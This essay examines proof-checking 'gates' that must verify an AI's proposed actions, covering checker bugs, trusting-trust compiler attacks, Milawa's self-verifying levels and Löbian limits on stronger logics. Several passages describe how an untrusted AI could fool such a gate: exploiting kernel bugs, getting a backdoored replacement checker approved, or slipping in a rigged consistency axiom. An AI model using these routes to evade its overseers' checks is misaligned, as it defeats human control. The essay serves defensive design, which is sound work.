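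These projects are useful even though they cannot remove the need to trust the logic. Programmers' mistakes caused most of the bugs described above, and according to the Lean postmortem, the Collatz bug was in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. A correctness proof has to cover every case, and it will fail at any case the programmer got wrong unless the kernel checking it has a bug that the proof happens to exploit. That is very unlikely for a proof written in good faith. If the untrusted AI wrote the proof, this would be the loophole to look for, and the users could check the proof with an unrelated proof assistant. Candle, a verified checker for HOL that Kumar helped to write, shows that a verified kernel is already practical for a simpler logic.

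### The software and hardware under the kernel

A verified kernel still needs a compiler, an operating system and a processor. The third OpenAI exploit was in Lean's *runtime*, the software that manages memory while the kernel is running. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when none are left. The count had 32 bits, so it returned to zero after about four billion references. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove a contradiction. Kernels that do not use the Lean runtime were unaffected.

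The same release stopped Lean from using old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because their bugs could also lead to unsound results. Earlier in 2026, *Who watches the watchers* reported a test of a verified program for handling compressed files. The proofs about the program did not cover the Lean runtime. The tester fed the program many altered files and found that a 156-byte file could make the runtime write outside the memory set aside for the data.

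Users of a proof assistant can also choose to trust its compiler. Lean's `native_decide` tactic compiles a program, runs it and accepts the result as proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* points out that people who allow this tactic have to trust the whole compiler, and that compiler bugs have already led to proofs of contradictions. Comparator forbids the tactic. Bugs of this sort can make a bad proof look very convincing. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a flaw outside the kernel, in a Lean function that cuts pieces out of text. Lean then marked a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked.

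Compilers can also contain deliberate attacks that are invisible in their source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the classic example in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Most compilers can compile their own source code. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program, and copies all of the attacker's changes into any new version of itself that it compiles. The attacker then removes the changes from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but any new version they build with the altered compiler will still contain the attack. An altered compiler could attack a kernel in the same way, for example by making it accept every proof that contains a certain number.

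David A. Wheeler developed a defence called *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose we suspect a compiler A, built by compiling source code *s* with an earlier copy of A, and we also have an unrelated compiler B.

1. We compile *s* with B to get a compiler C.
2. We compile *s* again with C to get a compiler D.
3. We compare D with A, bit by bit.

C will differ from A because B translates programs in its own way. But if B compiles *s* faithfully, C does exactly what *s* describes, so D is what a faithful compiler with source code *s* would produce from *s*. If A is also faithful to *s* and the compilation involves no randomness, D and A must be identical. If A contains a hidden attack, they will differ unless B contains an attack designed to reproduce it. A match therefore shows that A corresponds to its source code, but not that the source code is correct. The test also doesn't check the processor,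 so a cautious builder would run the kernels on different kinds of hardware.

Something like Thompson's attack could affect checkers that certify themselves. *The new Reflections on Trusting Trust*, by ezyang, discusses F*, a programming language whose type checker is powerful enough to verify its own code. A checker that always answered "correct" would also approve itself, so F*'s developers first proved their checker correct in Coq. After that, they can use each version to certify the next. But the certificate only shows that the checker follows a specification of F*'s rules, and the proofs that these rules make sense are still in Coq. If the developers change the rules without redoing those proofs, they may certify a checker that correctly implements unsound rules.

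### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A perfect kernel guarantees that a theorem follows from the axioms, but the theorem may not mean what its readers think. Suppose the builders of a gate write in Lean that a tank with a capacity of 100 cubic metres must never overflow. They record the water level *L* as a natural number and require the spare capacity, 100 − *L*, never to be negative. Natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean defines 100 − 110 as 0. The requirement is then true for every level, so an AI can prove in one line that any plan satisfies it, and every kernel will accept the proof because it is valid.

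*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* documents that mistakes like this are common enough to affect the tests used to compare AI provers. *ProofStudio* cites recent work on AI-written mathematics that found differences between the ordinary-language arguments and their formal versions. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts after a sign error invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it. Kang and Kim note that OpenAI's catalogue of formal proofs includes a striking result related to the Riemann hypothesis, but lists its own review status as "unchecked". To know whether the result is what it appears to be, a reader has to study the formal statement and all the definitions behind it.

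Comparator checks that the AI has proved the statement its users wrote. *The Equational Theories Project* warns that some AI tools edit theorem statements and definitions as well as proofs. But comparator will accept a proof of the faulty requirement about the tank if that requirement is the statement in the trusted file. Max and Thomas recommend treating new definitions with the same suspicion as new axioms.

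The builders can also test a specification before they use it, by proving that it rules out cases they know to be unacceptable. For the tank, they could try to prove that a level of 110 cubic metres violates the requirement, and the failure of that attempt would reveal the mistake. Such tests find only the errors somebody thinks to look for, but a gate's specification gets more use than an ordinary theorem, so its builders can justify spending much longer on it.

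## Replacing the proof checker without changing its logic

The people who run a gate may want to replace its proof checker even if they are happy with the checker's logic. The current checker may be slow, or it may require proofs to spell out every small step. Suppose the new checker is for the same theory T, and the specification and the world model stay the same. This is a mild change to the gate, and it avoids the Löbian obstacle.

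### Accepting no more than before

Write Old(*p*, φ) for "the old checker accepts *p* as a proof of φ", and New(*x*, φ) for the same statement about the new checker. The two may use different formats, so the old checker may be unable to read *x*. The new checker is a safe replacement if it accepts no more than before:

for every *x* and φ, if New(*x*, φ), then there is some *p* such that Old(*p*, φ).

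If the old checker works correctly, the last part means that T proves φ. So T has to prove

New(*x*, φ) → □φ,

whereas the self-modifying agent needed □φ → φ. Löb's theorem limits the step from "provable" to "true", and the new condition never takes that step. It compares two ways of checking symbols, so T can prove it in the same way as it proves that a sorting routine works. An exact copy of the old checker satisfies the condition trivially, because whatever has a proof has a proof. The agent in Fallenstein and Soares's model could not approve even an exact copy of itself.

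The builders still rely on their belief, held outside T, that T is sound. If T is sound, the condition is true, so everything the new checker accepts is a theorem of T and therefore true. The gate can also change checkers any number of times and keep the same theory, whereas the agent in the tower of theories lost a level with each rewrite.

T's consistency is not enough. Suppose T is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Then T proves that PA, and therefore T itself, has a proof of every sentence. So T also proves that *any* program accepts no more than the old checker, even a program that accepts everything. No calculation can refute this, because the condition sets no limit on the length of *p*. The builders can avoid the problem by requiring a translator that turns each *x* into a suitable *p*, with a formula that limits how long the translator may run. If such a claim is false,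 it fails for some particular *x*, and a calculation in T will show the failure, so a consistent T cannot prove the claim.

The gate also needs a separate rule for replacing its checker. Suppose the gate treated the replacement as an ordinary action, and the AI had to prove that the tank would never overflow afterwards by arguing that the new checker would approve only safe plans. That proof would need the reflection schema, just as the AI's first argument for the ten-hour repair did.

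### Milawa's eleven levels

*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a proof assistant that replaces its own checker in this way. Davis modelled it on ACL2, a prover that engineers use to verify hardware and software. Milawa's first checker, Level 1, accepts only the most basic steps of the logic, and Davis kept it simple enough for people to verify by reading it. Level 1 has 100 functions, compared with 2,000 in the finished prover (Myreen and Davis, 2011, *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover*).

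This checker is part of a 1,700-line kernel, which also includes a command called `switch` that replaces the checker with a function the user has defined. Before the replacement, the user must give a proof, accepted by the current checker, that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, a Level 1 proof of the same formula exists. Davis and Myreen (2015) call this the *fidelity claim* in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes the same approach for self-modifying systems in general, including gates whose acceptance rules can change.

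A small example shows how such a claim can be proved. Two of Milawa's basic rules are:

- For any formula A, we may write down ¬A ∨ A.
- From A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C, we may infer B ∨ C.

To get from A ∨ B to B ∨ A, a Level 1 proof needs three lines:

1. A ∨ B, which is given.
2. ¬A ∨ A, by the first rule.
3. B ∨ A, from lines 1 and 2 by the second rule, with A in place of C.

Level 2 accepts this exchange as a single step. To justify it, Davis wrote a function that produces the three lines for any A and B, and proved that the result is always a valid Level 1 proof of the right formula. Level 2 has 26 new rules like this one. If each new step can be expanded into Level 1 steps, so can a whole Level 2 proof.

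Level 1 had to check the proof of Level 2's fidelity, so that proof spells out every step. It contains 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Davis could not go straight to the finished prover, because a Level 1 proof of its fidelity would have been overwhelmingly large. He instead used Level 2 to verify Level 3, Level 3 to verify Level 4, and so on up to Level 11, which can carry out a series of tactics as one step.

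The gain in speed is large. Davis and Myreen took one theorem, the correctness of Milawa's expression evaluator, and had the system write a proof of it for each level. They measured the proofs in *conses*, the ordered pairs from which Lisp programs build their data.

| Checker | Size of the proof (million conses) | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | unfinished after using 25 gigabytes of memory | – |
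| Level 2 | 8,289 | 8 hours 44 minutes |
| Level 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| Level 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| Level 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| Level 11 | 27 | under 3 minutes |

A gate with the Level 2 checker would be of little use during a ten-hour repair if its proofs were this long. The improvement isn't steady, since Level 10 took slightly longer than Level 9 to check this theorem. The proofs for all the levels together contain 13,563 theorems and fill 8.4 gigabytes.

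Davis used the Level 11 prover itself to find these proofs, before he had any reason to trust it. Relying on a prover to verify itself, he writes, would be like asking someone "Do you ever lie?", so Level 11 output proofs that the lower levels could check. It served as the untrusted proposer, and a capable AI could do the same for a gate.

Davis's supervisor, Moore, points out in the abstract of his talk, *Milawa*, that when Level 11 accepts a formula, nobody has to produce a Level 1 proof, because Davis has proved that one exists. The Level 1 proof may be far too long for any computer to store. People who rely on Level 11 are therefore trusting a general argument about proofs that they may never be able to inspect.

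The fidelity claim protects only against a new checker that accepts too much. Davis and Myreen point out that installing a checker that accepts no proofs at all would be safe, though useless. Such a checker would also reject the proof needed to approve its own replacement. A gate's builders might therefore also require the new checker to accept everything the old one did. Milawa's higher levels do accept everything the earlier ones did, for convenience, but the kernel does not require this.

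### From the first checker to the machine code

Given the fidelity claims, anyone who trusts the kernel can trust Level 11. To show that the kernel can be trusted, Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a proof assistant related to HOL Light. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows this logic, and that a Lisp system called Jitawa runs the kernel correctly. They had written Jitawa for this purpose because ordinary Lisp systems are too large to verify. Its verified part consists of 8,200 machine instructions.

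Together, these results show that Milawa, running on Jitawa, either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas, however anyone uses the `switch` command. They do show, then, that the formulas Milawa accepts are true. By Gödel's theorem, Milawa's own logic could not have proved this, but HOL4's logic is stronger and could.

Davis and Myreen then ran the whole series of approvals on Jitawa, which took five days. They estimate that Milawa and Jitawa together took about four person-years of work. They admit that a sceptic could still doubt HOL4 and the software under it, their mathematical model of the processor, the processor itself, the operating system, or the definitions in the theorem. They expect a mainstream prover to be considerably harder to verify, because Milawa's logic and programming language are unusually simple.

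### Candle and F*

Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. According to Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025), Candle's correctness theorem covers the entire system down to the machine code. HOL4 checked this proof too.

Like HOL Light, Candle lets its users run programs next to the kernel, so the theorem has to cover programs nobody has written yet. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) explains that Candle rejects any user program that tries to construct a theorem directly or to write to an output channel reserved for the kernel. A program can still print text that looks like a theorem, so the guarantee applies only to what appears on the reserved channel. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* notes that this channel leads to the standard output unless someone redirects it. The builders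 of a gate would have to redirect it, or the gate might accept text that only looks like a theorem.

Abrahamsson and his colleagues first proved that every theorem on the channel follows from the rules of HOL. This is the condition for a safe replacement, with the written rules taking the place of the old checker. To conclude that the theorems are true, we also need HOL to be sound. HOL4 uses the same logic, so it can prove this only with an extra axiom like Harrison's. Candle's users also have to trust the processor model, the unverified code that handles input and output, and HOL4 itself.

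Candle's developers have already upgraded its kernel. Abrahamsson and Myreen (2023) added a function for fast computation and extended the soundness proof to cover it. This made some proofs that consist mostly of calculation several orders of magnitude faster. *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (2025) reports that the developers then added almost the same function to HOL4, where it made one large calculation about ten times faster. However, the soundness proof covers only Candle's version, so HOL4's users have to trust that the small changes made for HOL4 are harmless.

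The developers of F* went further by replacing Coq with their own checker after using Coq to verify it. *Self-certification* (2012) describes how they first verified it. They wrote the core of F*'s type checker in F* and ran it on its own source code, which produced a complete record of the typing steps. They exported this record to Coq, which checked it. From this check and other Coq proofs about F*'s rules, they concluded that the type checker was correct.

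Working without Coq from then on saved time and made the checker usable where Coq would be impractical, such as on a computer that must check a program from an untrusted source before running it. Users still had to trust Coq, the specification of F*'s rules, and F*'s compiler and runtime. As ezyang notes, nobody had certified the compiler or runtime.

### How a bad checker can approve a worse one

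Each of these approvals depends on the checker that gave it. Suppose the old checker has a bug that lets an AI prove a contradiction. The AI can then "prove" that a replacement checker that accepts everything accepts no more than the old one, and the old checker will approve it. The AI could also use a less conspicuous replacement that behaves normally except when a proof contains a secret mark, much like Thompson's altered compiler.

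Using a bug to get a replacement checker approved does more damage than using it to get a single dangerous action approved. Exploiting the bug may take an awkward input each time, as it did with some of the Lean bugs of 2026, but once the AI's program is in place, the AI no longer needs such inputs. Fixing the old checker doesn't help, because the gate no longer uses it. In a series like Milawa's, a false approval of Level 3 would leave no reason to trust Levels 3 to 11.

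New checkers can also inherit mistakes even when everyone acts in good faith. A checker that accepts nothing its predecessor rejected may still accept every invalid proof its predecessor accepted. Milawa had two minor bugs, one of which let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Neither seems to have been exploitable, but both had been there since 2009 and were visible in the text of Davis's dissertation, which many careful people had read. The thousands of theorems about the higher levels did not expose the bugs, because they used the kernel's definitions as the standard of correctness. Davis and Myreen found the bugs only when they compared the kernel with a separate description of the logic in HOL4.

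This suggests comparing a new checker with the written rules of T instead of the old program. The new checker is then not allowed to repeat the old one's mistakes, although the proof that it follows the rules still has to pass the old checker. Written rules also help when the program changes. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024), in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, report that many parts of Coq's kernel rely on unstated assumptions, which later changes can easily break.

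F* shows why it is hard to rule out a mistaken approval afterwards. The version of Coq that checked F*'s certificate in 2012 contained the flaw in template polymorphism, which developers did not fully fix until 2019. The certificate very probably didn't depend on the flaw, but a certificate written by an untrusted AI might have depended on it.

### Keeping the old checker and comparing others

The safest course is to keep the old checker running and require both checkers to accept each proposal. The new checker then adds no risk, even if nobody has proved anything about it. But this loses most of the new checker's speed advantage, because every proof must still exist in the old format. As a compromise, the gate could use the new checker for routine actions and require an old-format proof only for irreversible ones. Even then, old-format proofs can be too large. Milawa's table includes a moderately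 difficult theorem whose Level 1 proof would not fit into 25 gigabytes.

The builders can also store the proofs behind each approval and check them again whenever someone finds a bug. If a corrected Level 1 still accepts the proof about Level 2, and so on upwards, the series of approvals remains valid. If one of the proofs fails, the gate can return to the last level that passed. It should also recheck the proofs for any controllers still in use and switch to the fallback policy if one fails, although this cannot undo what the system has already done.

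Old checkers need maintenance to remain useful. Milawa's documentation, part of the ACL2 manual, has instructions for rechecking the proofs on several Lisp systems. The author has not tried these since his dissertation, and the documentation warns that some may no longer work.

A checker that shares no code with the old one gives better protection against inherited errors. Davis also recommends using computers from different factories. HOL4, HOL Light and the related system Isabelle/HOL can check one another's proofs, but Davis and Myreen reported in 2015 that this was difficult for proofs whose scripts ran to tens of thousands of lines. A proof that a new checker is faithful could easily be that long. Agreement between checkers is also weaker evidence if their programmers made the same mistake, as the programmers of Lean's kernel and nanoda did.

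Replacing a checker is rarely urgent. A gate may have only minutes to determine whether to close a drain, but a new checker can wait for weeks while experts study it and several other checkers examine the proof. The old checker keeps working in the meantime, so the only drawback of the delay is lost speed.

The exception is a checker with a known bug, but this urgent repair is often the easiest kind to approve. Suppose the new program runs the old one, then applies an extra test, and accepts a proof only if both succeed. Every proof it accepts is one the old checker also accepts, so it accepts no more than before. People can see this without relying on the faulty checker, regardless of who suggested the extra test. They still have to make sure that the test closes the loophole and doesn't reject so many valid proofs that the gate becomes useless.

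## Moving the proof checker to a stronger logic

All eleven of Milawa's levels check proofs in the same logic. Suppose the builders of a gate instead want to add an axiom, perhaps because it would make the AI's proofs shorter. The new checker would work in a theory T′ that contains T and also proves statements T cannot. This would break the rule that a new checker must accept no more than the old one, so the builders would need some other reason to trust it.

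### Why T cannot vouch for a stronger theory

Ideally, T would prove that T′ is sound, but it cannot even prove that T′ is consistent, for the same reason that PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. Write Con(T) for ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent, and Con(T′) for the same statement about T′. Since T′ contains T, if T proved Con(T′), it would also prove Con(T), which Gödel's second theorem rules out if T is consistent.

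This holds however harmless the new axiom is. The Löbian obstacle applies in full again, and no AI can get around it by finding a cleverer proof. The tower of theories doesn't help either, because an agent can only move down it to weaker theories.

### Adopting axioms on judgement

People can still adopt T′ for reasons they hold outside T. The smallest step is to add Con(T) as an axiom. The builders already believe that T is sound, since they rely on its proofs. A sound theory is consistent, so Con(T) is true, and adding a true axiom to a sound theory gives another sound theory. This step requires no new belief. Adding Con(T) would not be safe if the builders believed only that T is consistent. For example, if T is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", adding Con(T) makes the theory inconsistent.

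*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an online essay, suggests that an AI could do the same by believing, outside its logic L, that L is sound. A commenter replied that this gives a new system, L′, which includes the belief that L is sound but not that L′ is. An agent that reasons this way can trust agents that use L, but not agents that share its extra belief, including itself. For self-modifying agents, this is a good objection to the proposal. It matters less for a gate, because people hold the extra belief and no part of the machine has to justify it.

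In 1939, Alan Turing investigated what happens if we start with T, add Con(T), add the consistency of the result, and continue through the infinite ordinals. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, describes Turing's theorem. For any true statement of the form "for every number *n*, P(*n*)", where a computer can check each case, we can start from PA and describe the stages in a way that lets us prove the statement just after the first infinite stage.

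This is not a safe route to every true claim of that form, because the description of the axioms already contains the answer and the consistency statements contribute nothing to the proof. A simplified version of the trick shows why this matters for a gate. Suppose an AI cannot prove that its controller will keep a tank from overflowing. It defines a theory U, whose axioms are those of PA, plus 0 = 1 if the tank ever overflows in the world model. A computer can list these axioms by simulating the tank and adding 0 = 1 at the first overflow. If the controller is safe, U has the same axioms as PA. The AI then proposes "U is consistent" as a new axiom. This immediately implies that the tank never overflows, which is what the AI was supposed to prove, even though the axiom may look as harmless as Con(PA).

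Turing himself wrote that his result was "as usual" of no value. In 1962, Solomon Feferman showed that replacing the consistency statements with reflection schemas makes every true statement of arithmetic provable. However, *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) explains that his proof also relies on non-standard definitions of the axioms. The builders should therefore write the definition of any new theory themselves, even if the AI suggests only that the theory is consistent.

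For larger steps, the best precedent is set theory. ZFC leaves many central questions in set theory open, so set theorists have studied various possible new axioms. Walsh discusses a maxim of the philosopher Penelope Maddy, which for most theories that add such axioms amounts to preferring greater *consistency strength*. One theory has greater consistency strength than another if its consistency implies the other's, but not the reverse.

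The theories that arise in mathematical practice form a single line when ordered by strength. The stronger of any two proves every arithmetical statement (a statement about the natural numbers) that the weaker one proves, even when the two contradict each other about infinite sets. This is encouraging for a gate because claims about a computable world model are arithmetical, so experts who disagree about which sets exist could still agree on which controllers are safe.

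But the evidence comes only from what Walsh calls natural theories, and nobody has a precise definition of "natural". Walsh allows that the pattern might be an illusion caused by a lack of examples. Logicians can construct artificial exceptions, including sentences where adding either the sentence or its negation makes the theory stronger. Anyone following Maddy's maxim would then have reason to add both, even though they contradict each other. An untrusted AI could construct such sentences too, so the builders shouldn't let it choose axioms by strength alone.

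Experts have also made mistakes. In 1971, Kenneth Kunen proved that an axiom proposed by William Reinhardt contradicts the axiom of choice, which is part of ZFC. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, an ancestor of the logics of Rocq and Lean, turned out to be inconsistent. Other mathematicians found these errors by trying to use or refute the proposals, which is a good reason for a gate to adopt only axioms that people have studied for a long time.

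### Conservative extensions

The builders can avoid relying on this kind of judgement if the new axioms make no difference to the claims they care about. T′ is a *conservative extension* of T for a class of statements if it proves no statement in the class that T doesn't already prove. Write □′φ for "T′ proves φ". For a gate, the condition is

for every safety claim φ, □′φ → □φ.

This is the rule for replacing a checker again, restricted to safety claims, and T can often prove it for the same reason.

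For example, the continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the natural numbers but smaller than the real numbers. ZFC can neither prove nor refute it, if ZFC is consistent. Gödel showed how to define a collection of "constructible" sets that satisfies both ZFC and the continuum hypothesis and contains the same natural numbers. In any proof that uses the hypothesis, we can replace "every set" with "every constructible set" throughout. If the conclusion is about natural numbers, its meaning stays the same, so ZFC can prove it without the hypothesis. A gate based on ZFC could therefore add the continuum hypothesis without approving any new claims about a computable world model.

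*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) mentions another example, the theory ACA₀. It can describe sets of numbers as well as numbers, but it proves no more about numbers alone than PA does. Such extensions can still be useful. ACA₀ makes many arguments easier to write down, and some of its proofs are much shorter than any proof of the same statement in PA.

A conservative extension cannot prove any safety claim that the old logic could not. Requiring the extension to be conservative also rules out even the smallest step taken on judgement, which is adding Con(T) to T. Con(T) is the statement that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in T, which has the same form as "the tank does not overflow at any time". If the gate's safety claims include all statements of this form, then T plus Con(T) is not a conservative extension, because T does not prove Con(T).

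### Claims about every moment

If the new theory really is stronger, the builders may still only have to believe that it is consistent, depending on the form of the safety claims. Suppose T′ proves "for every *t*, S(*t*)", where S(*t*) means that the tank does not overflow in the first *t* minutes, and a computer can check S(*t*) for any particular *t*. If the claim were false, S(*t*) would fail for some *t*. As with the gate's present theory, a calculation in T′ would then prove this failure, and T′ would contradict itself. The claim is therefore true if T′ is consistent.

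The argument doesn't depend on what the new axioms imply about infinite sets. Even if T′ proved false statements of other kinds, its theorems of this form would still be true. A set theorist who doubts that a certain huge infinite set exists, but is confident that assuming its existence leads to no contradiction, could therefore accept a safety proof that uses that assumption.

T can carry out the same reasoning, so for every φ of this form,

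T ⊢ Con(T′) → (□′φ → φ).

Pakhomov and Walsh note that even a very weak theory of arithmetic proves that consistency is equivalent to reflection for such claims. The builders therefore need to supply only the sentence Con(T′) from outside T, not a whole reflection schema.

More goals fit this form than one might expect. Fallenstein and Soares apply it to an agent that wants a high total utility over an unlimited future. At each step *t*, the proposal gives a utility *u*ₜ and the fallback gives *v*ₜ, both between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the utilities at step *t* by a weight *γ*ₜ, and all the weights add up to a finite total. It needs a proof that

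Σ *γ*ₜ*u*ₜ ≥ Σ *γ*ₜ*v*ₜ,

where both sums go on forever. No finite calculation can settle this directly. But it is equivalent to the statement that for all numbers *N* and *M*,

(Σ *γ*ₜ*u*ₜ up to step *N*) + (Σ *γ*ₜ after step *N*) ≥ (Σ *γ*ₜ*v*ₜ up to step *M*).

The middle term is the most the proposal could still gain after step *N*. For example, with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, everything after the third step can add at most ⅛. A computer can check each case if it can calculate the utilities, the weights and the total of all the weights as fractions.

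The argument still does not cover claims that something eventually happens, such as "every alarm eventually gets a response", unless the builders add a deadline.

### An endless series of theories

Claims of this form also allow an agent to approve an unlimited series of successors without any help from people. Fallenstein defines a sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory is PA plus one axiom:

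Tₙ = PA + "if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

The definition looks circular because each theory refers to the next. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof that a similar definition in the 2013 tiling paper determines exactly one sequence of theories.

If ZFC is consistent, then for any particular *n* a calculation in PA confirms that *n* does not encode a contradiction. Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. By the argument above, Tₙ also proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves any claim of the form "for every *t*, S(*t*)", then that claim is true. An agent that reasons in T₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in T₂, and so on without end. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", provided a computer can check, for any given time,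 whether the world survives until then.

The proof that T₀ is consistent is ingenious.

1. We reason in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let *n* be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction.
2. The condition in Tₙ's extra axiom is then false, so the axiom adds nothing and Tₙ is equivalent to PA. The theory before it is equivalent to PA plus Con(PA), and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that all of these theories are consistent.
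3. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is the same as "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
4. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so by step 3 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ proved a contradiction, Tₙ could verify it while also proving that there was none. Each theory's extra axiom is therefore true, and all the theories are sound. This is the main improvement on the 2013 sequence, whose theories proved falsehoods.

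The theories get weaker as the index increases. Tₙ proves everything Tₙ₊₁ does and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. The sequence therefore shows that an agent can keep moving to slightly weaker theories forever without falling below PA, but it gives a gate no way to move to a stronger logic. Fallenstein adds that after some point, all the theories have the same *proof-theoretic ordinal*, a standard measure of strength, so further losses are too small to change it.

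The first agent also cannot use PA to prove in advance that every later agent will be able to approve its successor, even though each one can. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) cites a theorem by Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. It says that a computer can list a sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent, but that PA cannot prove, for any such sequence, that every theory in it proves the next consistent.

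How far the method extends depends on the form of the claim. For each form below, the question is whether a computer can list an endless sequence of theories that prove no false claims of that form, where each theory proves that the next one proves none.

| Form of claim | Example | Is there such a sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| For every *t*, S(*t*) | The tank never overflows | Yes |
| For every *x* there is a *t* such that S(*x*, *t*) | Every alarm eventually gets a response | Yes |
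| For every *x* there is a *t* such that for every *u*, S(*x*, *t*, *u*) | Every leak eventually stops for good | No |

Pakhomov and Walsh proved the last two results. To prove the impossibility result, they suppose that a sequence exists for claims of the third form. Removing its first theory leaves another sequence of the same kind. They use this to show that a weak theory of arithmetic, plus the statement that such a sequence exists, proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the combined theory is inconsistent, so no such sequence exists.

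An agent whose goals include claims of the third form therefore cannot use this method, whatever theories it is given. Łełyk and Walsh show that some sequences exist if we drop the requirement that a computer can list them, but a machine could not use those.

### Changing what counts as permission

Some researchers have tried to change the agent's reasoning instead of its axioms. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine that is allowed to act only after it has proved a sentence A. It might find a short proof that T proves A, while the proof of A is too long to write down. By Löb's theorem, the machine cannot in general infer A from □A, so it is not allowed to act, even though it knows a proof exists.

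The simplest remedy is to let the machine act on a proof of □A as well as a proof of A, and the builders of a gate could adopt this rule. If T is sound and proves □A, then T also proves A, and A is true, so the gate could accept much shorter proofs without approving anything that T doesn't already prove. But the builders would again need to believe that T is sound, since PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves □A for every A.

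Weaver points out that the rule doesn't cover every case. The machine might prove "for every *n*, T proves A(*n*)" but be unable to prove "for every *n*, A(*n*)". Or it might prove only that either A is true or T proves A. Weaver therefore adds a predicate to the logic, "assertible", which means roughly that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. If A holds, then A is assertible, but there is no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". The extended system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and the machine may act on "A is assertible" as it would on A. Weaver shows that if the original theory is sound, the extended system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible.

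One drawback is that the machine can no longer treat every sentence containing the new predicate as either true or false, because doing so would cause trouble with the sentence "This sentence is not assertible." The step from "assertible" to action also remains a rule that people have to accept from outside the system.

Approving a successor that acts independently is harder still. To allow this, Weaver introduces an infinite sequence of constants, each equal to the next one plus 1. Ordinary natural numbers cannot satisfy this condition, because counting down from any of them ends at zero. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard". He also suggests an easier alternative, close to the arrangement in guaranteed-safe AI, in which the second agent can prove theorems but not act. None of these methods shows that a stronger theory is safe, because Weaver's system justifies trusting only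 its own theorems.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) tries to block the derivation of Löb's theorem in logics of knowledge and belief. The derivation uses the principle that an agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ. Ahrenbach drops this principle but keeps the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. The resulting agents are sometimes unsure whether they know something, which he considers more realistic for humans.

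However, dropping the principle doesn't remove every contradiction. Let φ be the sentence "φ is not known". If φ were known, it would be true, and so it would not be known. Therefore φ is not known, which proves φ. In Ahrenbach's logics, the agent knows everything the logic proves, so φ is also known, which is a contradiction. This argument, a version of David Kaplan and Richard Montague's *knower paradox*, doesn't use the principle that Ahrenbach drops. His logics are therefore consistent only if they exclude this sentence, although he wants them to handle self-reference.

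A gate couldn't drop the principle anyway. If "known" means "proved in T", the principle is □φ → □□φ, which holds because checking a proof is a calculation that T can reproduce.

### Does a gate need a stronger logic?

The logics of existing proof assistants are already very strong. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is as strong as ZFC plus axioms that provide any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Most mathematics needs far less, and so does most software verification, which is largely about numbers, lists and the steps of a program. HOL is weaker than ZFC, but HOL4 was enough to verify Milawa down to the machine code. The obvious exception is proving that the checker's own logic is consistent. Harrison had to add an axiom to HOL to do this. A safety claim about a tank or a power grid is unlikely to need an extra axiom of this kind.

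The better argument for a stronger logic is that it can shorten proofs. In his 1936 *speed-up theorem*, Gödel pointed out that a stronger theory can have enormously shorter proofs of statements that a weaker theory T also proves. Consistency statements are an example. Let F(*n*) be the statement that no proof in T with at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, it can prove F(*n*) for any particular *n*, because there are only finitely many texts that short to check.

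In T plus Con(T), the proof of F(*n*) takes a few lines for any *n*, and its length grows only with the number of digits in *n*. In T, for theories such as PA and ZFC, the length of the shortest proof grows at least as fast as some fixed root of *n*. If *n* is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and the root is the tenth root, this is 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A gate with limited memory could therefore never accept F(*n*) using T, but could easily accept it using T plus Con(T).

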